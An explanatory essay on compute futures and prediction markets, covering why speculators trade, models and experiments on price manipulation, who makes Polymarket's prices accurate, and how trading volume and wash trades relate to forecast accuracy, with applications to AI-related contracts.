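### Computing time cannot be stored

If nobody uses a chip for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. A trader can't buy cheap GPU-hours in March and sell them in June, so speculators can't smooth rents the way grain traders smooth the price of corn.

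Storage also stops the futures price of corn from rising far above today's price, because grain elevators can profit from the gap. Compute can't be stored, so if it rents for $2 in March and the June futures price is $4, nobody can make a certain profit. This partly helps forecasters, because the June futures price of compute has to come from what traders think will happen in June. When corn is plentiful, its futures price is mostly today's price plus the cost of storage.

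The June price is still not a pure forecast. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) identifies electricity as the closest precedent because it is also hard to store and has a mature futures market. Electricity prices can briefly rise to more than a hundred times their normal level, so buyers may pay extra for futures to avoid that risk. If developers likewise pay $2.80 for June compute that they expect to cost $2.60, the futures price is 20 cents higher than their forecast.

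Futures could still affect actual rents. A developer can postpone a training run if compute looks cheaper in June than in March. This shifts demand between months, much as storage shifts supply. An investor who expects high rents can buy chips, which last for years but lose value as better ones appear. A provider could keep chips idle to push up the index. Kilian and Murphy used inventories to look for speculation in oil. A similar test for compute would need figures on idle chips. The CFTC asked whether a futures market would change what providers disclose about how much capacity they are using.

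### What a rental price reveals about AI

The price of renting a chip depends on supply, including chip and energy costs, and on demand from people who train and use AI models. The CFTC quotes Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which argues that compute futures would help financial markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". That is plausible for how much people spend on AI and how widely they use it, but the price is a much weaker guide to what AI models can do.

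The same improvement in AI can raise or lower GPU rents. Suppose researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power. If customers then run three times as many tasks, they need 50% more GPU-hours, and rents tend to rise. If they run only 50% more tasks, they need 25% fewer GPU-hours, and rents tend to fall.

Rents also change for reasons unrelated to better models. A delay in chip production or a shortage of electricity can raise them, and H100 rents can fall because newer chips are available. The price of using AI models is also hard to interpret, because it can fall while AI continues to advance. Xing estimates that a million output tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about $60 in early 2023 and less than $1.50 two years later.

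An event contract can pay out based on an AI result, such as which model tops a leaderboard or whether an AI system wins a mathematics prize. Its price is easier to interpret than the rental price of computing power, but the contract covers only one result.

### Event contracts beside futures

Kalshi already lists event contracts on GPU rents. On 6 August 2026, one such contract cost 30 cents and would pay $1 if the average rent of Nvidia's H200 chip that month exceeded $5 an hour (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*).

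With enough of these contracts, a firm could approximate a futures hedge. The developer that needs 100,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 would spend an extra $10,000 for every 10-cent rise in the rent. It could buy 10,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the rent exceeds $2.60, another 10,000 for $2.70, and so on. If the rent ended just above $3.00, five sets of contracts would pay a total of $50,000, less what the developer paid for all the contracts. If the rent fell, the developer would lose only the cost of the contracts.

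A set of event contracts also makes a better forecast than a single futures price. A futures price of $2.50 might mean that traders are confident the rent will be near $2.50, or that they expect it to be either $1.50 or $3.50. The event contracts would show which, because each price is roughly the probability that the rent will exceed a certain level.

So far, however, few people trade these contracts. Trading volume through 27 July was $4.4 million for Kalshi's GPU contracts and $285,000 for Polymarket's, according to the research firm Allium, which Roberts cites. Allium also found that two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from its final price. That error is large for a contract on a monthly average, because traders can already look up most of the month's rental prices by then.

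The usual contrasts between commodity futures and event contracts therefore need checking against a third case, futures that settle in cash against an index.

**The payoff of a contract on AI results depends on an outside fact.** Buying a contract on a leaderboard doesn't change which answers voters prefer, and even if the price is wrong, the contract eventually settles at zero or a dollar. Corn traders who store grain do change the price they are betting on. Compute futures fall in between, because the index comes from a separate rental market, but some of the companies in that market would also trade the futures. Ty Greenberg of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, whom Kutler quotes, argues that compute also lacks the easily observed event that settles a bet on a prediction market. For many AI contracts this difference is small, because private companies calculate leaderboard scores as well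 as compute indexes.

**Nobody can corner the supply of contracts.** Exchanges create event contracts in pairs as traders ask for them, and futures don't run out either. The onion corner worked because sellers had to deliver actual onions. Compute futures settle in cash, which rules out a corner, although someone could still manipulate the index.

**Neither event contracts nor computing time has a stock to hoard.** A provider that keeps chips idle comes closest to hoarding, and it can raise the rents its customers pay. A trader who buys thousands of contracts on a leaderboard doesn't make AI models scarcer or more expensive.

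**A more substantial difference is that few businesses need leaderboard contracts as a hedge.** Developers' bills and data centers' revenues move with the rental price of computing power, but few companies have costs that depend on a leaderboard. Some could still hedge against other AI events. For example, a software firm that expects to lose $200,000 if an AI company releases a competing product by June could insure itself fully by buying 200,000 contracts at 30 cents each, for a total of $60,000.

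The firm would have trouble finding enough sellers. In July, traders held about 517,000 open contracts in all of Kalshi's GPU markets, so one modest hedge would equal almost two-fifths of the total. The Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie told Roberts that Kalshi lacks the infrastructure and capital to transfer risk safely on a large scale. Xing lists conditions for the success of new futures markets from a 1986 study by Deborah Black, including strong demand for hedging and the lack of a substitute. A company that fears Google's success in AI might find it simpler to buy shares in Google's parent company, though the share price also depends on much else.

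**A wrong price on an AI result harms outsiders only if they act on it.** Otherwise, it just moves money from some traders to others. When onions fell to 10 cents a bag, by contrast, growers lost money whether or not they had ever traded futures. Suppose a company would spend $1 million preparing for a rival's new model only if the release were more likely than not. If a contract on the release trades at 70 cents when the true chance is 30%, the company spends the money because the price is wrong. Compute futures could do harm in both ways, by misleading people who plan data centers and by giving providers a reason to distort rents.

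### Who pays the speculator

A speculator's winnings come from someone else's losses, so it isn't obvious why anyone would take the other side of the trade. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that, under certain conditions, private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade. Their result, known as the no-trade theorem, assumes that people have already made any trades they want for other reasons, such as reducing risk. It also assumes that they would interpret the same evidence in the same way and that each knows the others are rational.

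Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1. Ann then does research that moves her estimate to either 70% or 30%. Ben knows that she has done the research but not what she found. If Ann offers to buy the contract for 55 cents, Ben can infer that her estimate is now 70%. Selling at 55 cents would cost him 15 cents on average, so he refuses. He would sell at 70 cents, but at that price Ann expects no profit.

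If Ann expects Ben to learn her news for free this way, she has no reason to do the research, a problem Grossman and Stiglitz described. A market with only rational speculators would therefore have little trading, and its price would reflect little new information.

People do trade in real markets, partly because they overrate their own knowledge. Ben might decide that Ann's research is poor and sell to her anyway. Some speculators therefore profit from others who overestimate how much they know. These overconfident traders aren't a dependable long-term source of trading, since many of them will run out of money or learn from their losses.

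Hedgers are a steadier source of income for speculators because their money buys them protection against price changes. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2.50 per GPU-hour but buys futures at $2.55 in case the price rises. A speculator who sells it 137 contracts earns about $5,000 on average, and the developer avoids the risk of a rise that could cost it $50,000. Speculators earn less if data centers want to sell as many futures as developers want to buy, because the two groups can then trade with each other.

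Hedgers also need speculators. Roberts mentions that a West Coast exchange tried to set up futures on California almonds but failed, partly because it attracted too few speculators.

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to prediction markets in *Why Prediction Markets Aren't Popular* (2024). They divided traders into savers, gamblers and sharps, who trade because they think they know better than the market. In the stock market, savers accept small losses to sharps because companies earn profits and shares tend to grow in value. An event contract earns no profits for its holders to share, so it is a poor place for savings. Gamblers prefer exciting bets that end soon. Without savers or gamblers to trade against, sharps have little reason to take part.

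Sports betting has since brought many gamblers to prediction markets, but people who bet for fun choose subjects they enjoy. Kalshi's market on the Super Bowl halftime show had over ten times the volume of all its GPU contracts through July. Gamblers' losses therefore pay for research mostly on entertaining questions. A monthly contest between well-known AI companies may attract enough gamblers, but a contract on an obscure safety test probably won't, even if governments would find the forecast more useful.

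For such a question, a sponsor could pay the traders. The economist Robin Hanson designed one method, in which a computer program always offers to trade. Someone who moves the program's price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the event occurs and b ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] if it does not, where b is an amount the sponsor chooses. Traders can expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct.

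Suppose again that $500 of research would show that a contract trading at 60 cents is worth 70. If the sponsor sets b at $23,150, a trader who corrects the price gains about $3,570 if the event occurs and loses about $6,660 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance that the event occurs, the trader's expected profit is $500, just enough to pay for the research. The sponsor expects to lose the same $500 but has to set aside much more, because it would lose about $21,000 if traders pushed the price almost to zero and the event didn't occur.

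Anyone can read the resulting price for free, so a company that wants the forecast may wait for someone else to sponsor it. The exchange may have a better reason to sponsor it. Kalshi's head of research, Nicole Kagan, told Roberts that the company's ability to create compute markets quickly will give it a data advantage. If Kalshi can earn money from that data, it can afford to lose some on the trading that produces the data.

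## Experiments with traders who try to mislead the market

Someone who wants the public to believe a forecast can try to move the price in a prediction market. An investor in an AI company, for example, might buy contracts that pay out if the company's next model succeeds, until success looks likely, and treat the losses as an advertising expense. Economists have modeled such manipulators, paid people to act as manipulators in laboratories, and made random trades in real markets to see how long the price stayed wrong. Their results disagree, largely because the markets differed in how much other traders could earn by correcting the price.

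### How much one informed trader reveals

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled a market with one informed trader, who knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Competing market makers see only the total of all orders. Heavy buying is a sign of good news, so they raise the price in proportion to it:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the informed trader's order, u is the noise traders' combined order, and λ is how far each contract moves the price.

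The informed trader knows that buying raises the price. If the asset is worth v, an order for x contracts earns (v − p₀ − λx)x on average, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). An order of that size moves the price halfway from p₀ to v. Competition leaves the market makers with no profit on average, so they set the price at their best estimate of v given the total order. If s is the standard deviation of the asset's value and z is that of the noise traders' order, this requires λ = s/(2z).

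Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents, s is 10 cents and z is 1,000 contracts. Each contract bought raises the price by 0.005 cents. An event contract's worth here means the probability that an informed person would give the event. An informed trader who knows the contract is worth 70 cents buys 1,000 contracts, raising the price to 65 cents on average. The trader's average profit is therefore 5 cents a contract, or $50. The trader's expected profit before learning the news is also $50, and in general it equals sz/2.

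One informed trader's orders remove exactly half of the uncertainty, measured by variance. In the example, the variance falls from 100 to 50, so the typical error falls from 10 cents to about 7. The amount of noise trading doesn't affect the price's accuracy. If noise traders double their orders, each contract moves the price half as far, and the informed trader buys twice as many contracts and makes twice the profit, $100. Repeated trading reveals more of the trader's information, and Kyle showed that if trading is continuous, the price reflects all of it by the end.

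Several informed traders reveal more in a single round than one would, because they compete. Each ignores that buying more raises the price for the others, so together they buy more than a single trader would. When Kyle's algebra is extended to N traders with the same information, the share of uncertainty they reveal is N/(N + 1), which is 80% for four traders and 90% for nine. Each trader's expected profit is sz/[√N(N + 1)]. In the example, it falls from $50 for one trader to $10 each for four. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, proved that models of this type still have exactly one linear solution when traders have different pieces of information.

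Noise therefore improves the price only if the profits from it attract more informed traders. If research costs $10, the market in the example can support four informed traders. If the noise doubles, it can support six, and the share of uncertainty their trades remove rises from 80% to 86%. Kyle's traders are indifferent to risk. In Grossman and Stiglitz's example, where traders dislike risk, extra research only cancelled out the extra noise.

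Economists can estimate λ from real trades. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) adapted Kyle's measure to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed trading moved prices more in single-name markets than in those on broad subjects.

### A manipulator as a source of noise

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to Kyle's model. This trader wants both profit and a price near a target, and the loss from missing the target grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure of the target.

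Suppose the market makers expect a manipulator to buy 2,000 contracts. They subtract 2,000 from the total order before they set the price, so a manipulator who buys exactly that many has no effect. Buying 3,000 raises the price, and buying only 1,000 lowers it, even though the manipulator wants it to rise. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulation affects the price, and it acts like any other noise.

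Informed traders can pay for research with the profits they make from that noise. Suppose the manipulator's unpredictable orders double the noise in the example above, so that six informed traders can cover their costs instead of four. The price then becomes more accurate on average and harder to move. An unexpected order for 1,000 contracts would have moved the price by 4 cents before anyone expected a manipulator, but now moves it by only 1.75 cents.

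In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends the result against a writer who feared that coal and oil companies would manipulate markets on climate change. He accepts that a particular purchase can push the price the wrong way, but his claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything the other traders might know. If people know that manipulators may be present, they expect to win money from them, so they do more research.

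This argument depends on several conditions. Traders must expect manipulation and be right, on average, about its direction and strength. If nobody expects a manipulator, even a predictable push moves the price. Informed traders must also have enough money and risk tolerance to bet against the manipulator. Kyle noted that extra noise would no longer be harmless in his model if the informed trader disliked risk. Finally, traders must be able to learn more than they already know, so larger profits don't help if the only useful facts are inside an AI company and outsiders cannot find them. The first version of the paper had a less cautious title, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004).

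### Paid manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a 2006 experiment. People traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values. Nobody could tell the value from their own clue, but the group could work it out by combining their clues. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned a bonus for a higher price, whatever the asset was worth. These traders bid more, but the others anticipated this and changed the prices at which they would trade. Prices were no less accurate than in sessions without manipulators.

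The manipulators didn't make the forecasts more accurate either. Kyle's model would predict this, because the experimenters handed out the clues for free, so the manipulators' losses could not pay for extra research. The experiment supports the claim that traders can see through manipulation, but it could not test the more surprising claim that manipulation improves the forecast.

In a later experiment, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone (*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*). This is closer to the position of a journalist who quotes a prediction market. Some traders had a stake in the outsiders' forecasts and tried to move the price to influence them. The forecasts were still about as accurate as they were without these traders.

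*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports an experiment in which manipulators succeeded. They had plenty of money and no incentive except to mislead forecasters. They made the price uninformative and misled people who relied on it. An investor who hopes to raise an AI company's value by billions of dollars would resemble these manipulators more than those in the 2006 experiment, who gave up trading profits for a modest bonus.

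Deck and colleagues also found that manipulators mainly affected completed trades rather than the bids and offers still waiting in the order book, so how a site displays its market may matter. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, found that people forecast better when they saw every bid, offer and trade as it happened than when they saw only a summary of trading prices. Polymarket displays the price of the last trade when the gap between bids and offers is wide, so a manipulator in a quiet market may be able to change the displayed probability with one small purchase.

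### Attacks on election markets

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied three American election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the online exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 points to 10 within three minutes. Five minutes after the selling began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An attack in September had cut the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

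Traders corrected the price within minutes, and the October seller would have lost more than a tenth of an investment of about $20,000 by buying the contracts back at once. But newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, reported the crash, and the publicity lasted longer than the price change. Rhode and Strumpf observe that the attack may have succeeded as a way of getting attention. A full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000.

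Between 1880 and 1944, party officials openly bet on their own candidates on Wall Street. From newspapers of the time, Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 reports of betting odds and 46 accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. By the time newspapers carried accusations that Democrats had manipulated a presidential market, the Democrat's price had typically jumped by about 12 points over two days. It then fell back sharply. When races for governor and mayor are included, the rise was smaller but had not fully disappeared after five days, which suggests that manipulation lasted longer in the smaller markets. However, the accusations are imperfect evidence because genuine news may have moved some of these prices.

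The third part of the study avoids that problem because one of the two researchers did the trading. During the 2000 presidential campaign, this researcher traded in the Iowa market 11 times, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's volume. The researcher made them late in the evening, when few people were watching, so that the price would be most likely to stay wrong. Half of the effect on the price still disappeared within two hours, and the rest within 12.

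The Iowa market offered two kinds of contract on the same election, one on who would win and one on each party's vote share. When the researcher traded only one kind, the price of the other hardly moved, so other traders apparently did not mistake these trades for news about the election.

### Small pushes on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, into three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and they left the third group alone. Each market had at least ten traders, and the average was 27. They spent at most 200 mana (Manifold's play money), worth $2, on moving each price.

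The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Traders partly corrected the prices, and most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared how much of the push traders reversed in different kinds of market:

| Type of market | Share of the push reversed within a week | Share in the other markets |
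|---|---:|---:|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% |
| More total volume than the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume could easily be due to chance. Busier markets may also differ in other ways. But all four differences are in the direction the theory predicts. More traders help but don't solve the problem, since even the most popular quarter of the markets, averaging 56 traders, reversed only 37% of the push in a week.

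Play money does not seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. Moving a price cost $15.72 on average. The gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down narrowed, but prices in the first group remained higher on every day of the six-day comparison. Among markets with recent trading, the reversal was 43%, close to the 51% in the main experiment.

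The trades made each forecast only slightly less accurate. Moving an accurate price by 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected Brier score. After 60 days, about 2.8 points of the price change remained on average, which adds less than 0.001. However, Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market and chose the direction at random. Someone trying to mislead the market could buy again whenever the price fell back, and would always push it the same way.

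### Why some prices recovered and others did not

On TradeSports, the October seller stood to lose more than $2,000, and other traders could make a similar amount by correcting the price. On Manifold, they could make a few cents. A computer program there holds Yes and No shares and, in the common case, sets prices so that the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares stays constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulated example, the program starts with 1,000 shares of each, so the price is 50%.

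Someone who spends about 106 mana on Yes shares in this market raises the price from 50% to 55%. If 50% was correct, the buyer can expect to lose 5 mana, and a trader who moves the price back can expect to gain 5 mana. That was worth 5 cents when the experiment took place, which is little reward for reading the question, let alone researching the answer.

Traders also need a reason to think that the price is wrong. Bettors on the 2004 election had polls and months of news, so a fall from 54 to 10 without any news looked like a mistake. On an obscure question, a rise from 40% to 45% could easily mean that somebody has learned something. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted partly because the new prices were believable. In their simulation, traders with fixed opinions reverse about 40% of a push and then stop, because they have limited money and dislike risk, while traders who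 adopt the market price as their own opinion reverse none of it. Markets with a matching forecast on Metaculus recovered faster, perhaps because traders could compare the price with that forecast.

The experiments also differ in size. Rhode and Strumpf made 11 trades in a single election, so they could have missed a small lasting effect that shows up clearly across 817 markets.

These results are compatible with Hanson and Oprea's theory. The traders on Manifold had little reason to expect manipulation and almost nothing to gain by researching it. Manipulators improve accuracy only when other traders can make a good profit by correcting them, which is often not the case in small markets.

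### Thinly traded questions about AI

Many questions about AI resemble those in the Manifold markets more than they resemble a presidential election. Few people follow an obscure safety test, for example, and there are no polls on it. A company's backers may want its next model to seem imminent, and campaigners may want a dangerous capability to seem close. In a market with a few dozen traders and little money at stake, either group could probably raise the probability by several percentage points for a few dollars and still see some of the effect two months later.

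A sponsor can make misleading the market more expensive. In the subsidized market described earlier, where Hanson's trading program used a b of $23,150, someone who pushes an accurate price from 60 to 70 cents expects to lose about $520. Whoever pushes it back expects to gain the same amount, which is enough to pay for some research. A second forecast from people who don't trade would also help, and might cost much less.

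Prices can be too high even when nobody is trying to mislead. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. Other traders produced the excess optimism within a day of a market's opening, even when the person never traded. The correction came late. The person's own orders accounted for 38% of the price's eventual movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

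A contract on whether an AI company will meet its own deadline loosely resembles these markets, since the company knows much more about its progress than the people betting on it. However, traders priced outside events almost correctly, and that category included technology releases. The optimism found in these markets is a reason to check AI contracts for the same bias, but it doesn't show how large the error is in those contracts.

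A manipulator may also try to change the outcome itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that traders did this in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts.

### When people act on the price

A false price does more harm if people believe it and change their plans. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that a widely quoted price can shape events as well as forecast them. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate without knowing whether others share their doubts. A public price makes those doubts common knowledge, so donors, journalists and party officials can act on them together. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's price for Biden's withdrawal reportedly rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. People deciding whether to abandon Biden could then consider the market's reaction as well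 as the debate.

How much a change in price changes the true probability matters to a manipulator. Suppose every 10-point rise in the price of a contract on an AI company's success attracts enough investors and engineers to raise the true chance by 1 point. Pushing the price from an accurate 30% to 50% then raises the true chance to 32%. The price is still 18 points too high, so other traders can profit by correcting it. The new price would be accurate only if the true chance rose as much as the price. A higher price can also lower the true chance, for instance if it leads a rival to work harder.

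Nechepurenko says this happens under certain conditions, and that prices should have the most influence when a move lasts, many traders take part and other platforms show similar prices. The evidence that forecasts influence ordinary voters is mixed, and the argument relies more on their influence on politicians, donors and the press.

To identify influential price moves, Nechepurenko proposes an index that multiplies three measures: how long a move persists, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the positions are spread among traders. Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11 points immediately after the debate, but only 2 points remained four hours later. It also rose by 11 points after the assassination attempt in July, and that rise lasted. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt. These scores are rough because they assume a moderate concentration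 of traders for every event. The comparison also doesn't show whether donors or journalists responded more to the second event.

The index is vulnerable to manipulation because one-sided trading raises the score, although the paper acknowledges that such trading can also be a sign of manipulation in a thin market. The persistence of a price change is weak protection too, since the changes Rasooly and Rozzi caused contained no information but were still visible after 60 days. The spread of positions would expose one large buyer, but a patient manipulator could divide the purchases among many accounts.

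## Which traders made Polymarket's prices accurate

On Manifold, traders had reversed less than half of a random price change after two months. Polymarket has far more traders, and they bet real money, so correcting a wrong price there should pay better. In April 2026, Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung published a working paper on who corrects Polymarket's prices, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* Because Polymarket's trades are public on a blockchain, they could follow 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

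Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn profits consistently, and that their trades bring most of the new information into prices. He rejects the common "wisdom of crowds" explanation, which holds that prices are accurate because each trader knows a little and their mistakes cancel out.

### Telling skill from luck

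With so many accounts, thousands will make money by chance. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the study compared the direction of each account's trades with random directions. In effect, the test keeps the events that an account bet on but chooses its side in each by coin flip. Repeating this many times gives the range of profits that luck alone would produce. An account counts as skilled if its real profit is above that range.

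A short record rarely passes such a test. Someone betting by coin flip would win at least eight out of ten even-money bets about 5% of the time, but would win at least 80 out of 100 less than once in a billion attempts.

The study used accounts with at least ten trades. It classed 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, as skilled, and another 0.1% as market makers. The remaining accounts either lost persistently or had gains and losses that could be luck.

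Some of the 54,000 could be lucky too. If nobody had any skill, a test that passes one account in forty by luck would still pass 43,000 out of 1.72 million. But 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again when the test used trades outside the original sample, which is more convincing evidence of skill. If they had only been lucky, they would have passed again at about the same low rate as the whole population. The other 56% may have been lucky the first time, lost their edge, or traded too little for the test to detect it.

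Total profit is a poor guide to skill. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts qualified as skilled, because one large lucky bet can earn more than hundreds of small good ones. Anyone who copies the most profitable accounts is therefore mostly copying traders who got lucky.

The test doesn't distinguish between kinds of skill. It pools sports, politics and cryptocurrency markets, so a program that reacts to Bitcoin's price within a second can qualify alongside a person who has studied Senate races for months. The person's trades may give outsiders information they could not have looked up, which is much more useful in a forecast than the program's information, since everyone will have that a moment later.

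### Who pays for the accuracy

Gomez-Cram reports that skilled traders' orders predicted both later prices and final outcomes, and that these traders reacted to news as soon as it arrived. If the same winning bets were used both to identify skilled traders and to measure how well they predicted outcomes, part of this result follows from how the traders were selected. That is another reason to give most weight to the result on trades outside the original sample.

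Most accounts, which together produced most of the trading volume, did not make prices more accurate. Their losses funded the informed minority, as in the models of Kyle and of Grossman and Stiglitz. However, skilled traders and market makers together took only a little over 30% of all gains, according to crypto.news. Because total gains equal total losses before fees, up to 70 cents of every dollar lost went to other traders, many of them merely lucky, which makes noise trading an expensive way to pay for research.

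More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 US midterm elections lost money, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

If 3% of accounts produce most of the accuracy, a smaller market might forecast just as well. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* gives arguments for and against this. Fewer noise traders would mean fewer misleading orders, but also less reward for research. A large crowd may also hold pieces of information that no small group has.

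In Siemroth's theory, a few rich traders are enough to make prices accurate. Someone who can bet $1 million has more reason to research a question than someone who can bet $100, and can also move the price further. The best-informed people then have the most influence, without anyone selecting them. The theory depends on wealthy traders researching the question rather than betting on a hunch.

### Suspected insiders

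Some traders win because they already know the answer. The study flagged about 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders, based on each account's full history of use, and its skill test excludes them by design. Crypto.news reports that these accounts moved prices faster, but that their trades were tied to isolated events. The data cover 98,906 events, according to The Jerusalem Post, so insiders are unlikely to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

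Nobody knows how many of the flagged accounts belonged to insiders. Another search, by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, found more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket between February 2024 and February 2026. Nearly 70% of them won. Mitts estimates in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that the bets made a total profit of $143 million, or about $680 each. The profit is stronger evidence of insider trading than the win rate, because bets bought at 70 cents should win 70% of the time without inside information.

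Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* argues that informed traders have a reason to prefer Polymarket to Kalshi, the other leading exchange, because Kalshi must police fraud under federal rules while Polymarket's legal position was still unclear. Once an insider trades, the price becomes a better forecast for people who only read it. But market makers who fear such trades offer worse terms, which makes other people's research less profitable.

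### More trading and better forecasts

If informed traders are drawn to markets where others lose money, busier markets should be more accurate. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) tested this on Polymarket and Kalshi. Its writer created Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting.

He started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and removed categories he thought could never be useful, which left 13,500. He then used AI tools to pick out 6,797 that might help someone make a decision, such as markets on wars, tariffs or recessions. Of these, 5,703 had resolved. He compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market ended with what happened.

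Markets with higher trading volume were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. This was true on both platforms, for both the useful markets and the rest. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant link between volume and accuracy. Asterisk suggests that popular short markets may attract people betting for entertainment before experts have time to arrive, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume.

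Higher volume may make prices more accurate even if the data show no correlation between the two. People bet most on uncertain and exciting events, which are hard to forecast, and this could hide the benefit of volume. A market's total volume also includes trades made after the price that the analyst scored, and trades in the last week cannot have improved a forecast from the month before.

The industry's growth has not clearly improved accuracy either. Accuracy in Asterisk's useful markets improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving. Most of the growth was in other markets. Sports made up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's.

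Some markets are clearly too small to be reliable. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19, which averaged $8,000 in trades each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one contract gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, and they did. Events given a 3% chance should happen occasionally, but Asterisk reports several large misses among these contracts.

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, studied the 1,000 largest Polymarket markets and could score 679 of them. They measured attention by volume and by the number of transactions and accounts. Averaged across their groups, prices a week before a market ended were about 8 percentage points from the outcome (0 or 100) in the quarter of markets with the most attention, and about 18 points in the others.

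The paper concludes that Polymarket is mainly an information market, because 68% of the volume was in markets it classifies as well calibrated. But it applies that label to any market whose price was within 25 points of the outcome. A 60% forecast can never qualify, even if 60% is the correct probability, because the outcome is always 0 or 100. The measure therefore favors questions whose answers were nearly certain a week before they were resolved, and markets with more trading may have included more of these questions.

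Their error measure also rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an error of 42 points if they forecast 70%, but only 30 points if they forecast 100%. The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error.

More trading makes a price harder to move, though the price can still be wrong. In the 2024 presidential market, according to research cited by Nechepurenko, the effect of an order on the price fell by more than a factor of ten as the election approached. That protects against manipulation and lets informed traders place larger bets.

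### Volume that nobody risked

Published trading volumes can also be too high. Polymarket's blockchain records contain both sides of each match, so adding up every entry counts the same trade twice. Mancino and colleagues count each trade once and get a total of $28.4 billion for Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, compared with $24.4 billion for Kalshi.

Wash trading is harder to remove. A wash trader takes both sides of a trade, for instance by selling contracts from one of their own accounts to another. Passing the same $1,000 of contracts back and forth 100 times adds $100,000 to the volume, although the trader risks almost nothing. People may do this to make a market look popular or to earn a platform's rewards for active users.

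Informed traders can profit from people who bet for fun, which gives them a reason to learn more. They gain nothing from wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves, so doubling a market's volume this way adds no such incentive. Wash trades would therefore weaken any link between volume and accuracy in the data, even if real trading makes prices more accurate.

One person can own many accounts, so counting accounts does not show how many people were trading. Mancino and colleagues found that, in the most popular markets, the largest account made only about 6% of the trades by value. But the French trader known as Théo, who bet on Donald Trump in 2024, divided his position among four accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of all Yes shares on a Trump win, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. Some of the 3.14% of accounts classed as skilled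 may likewise share an owner.

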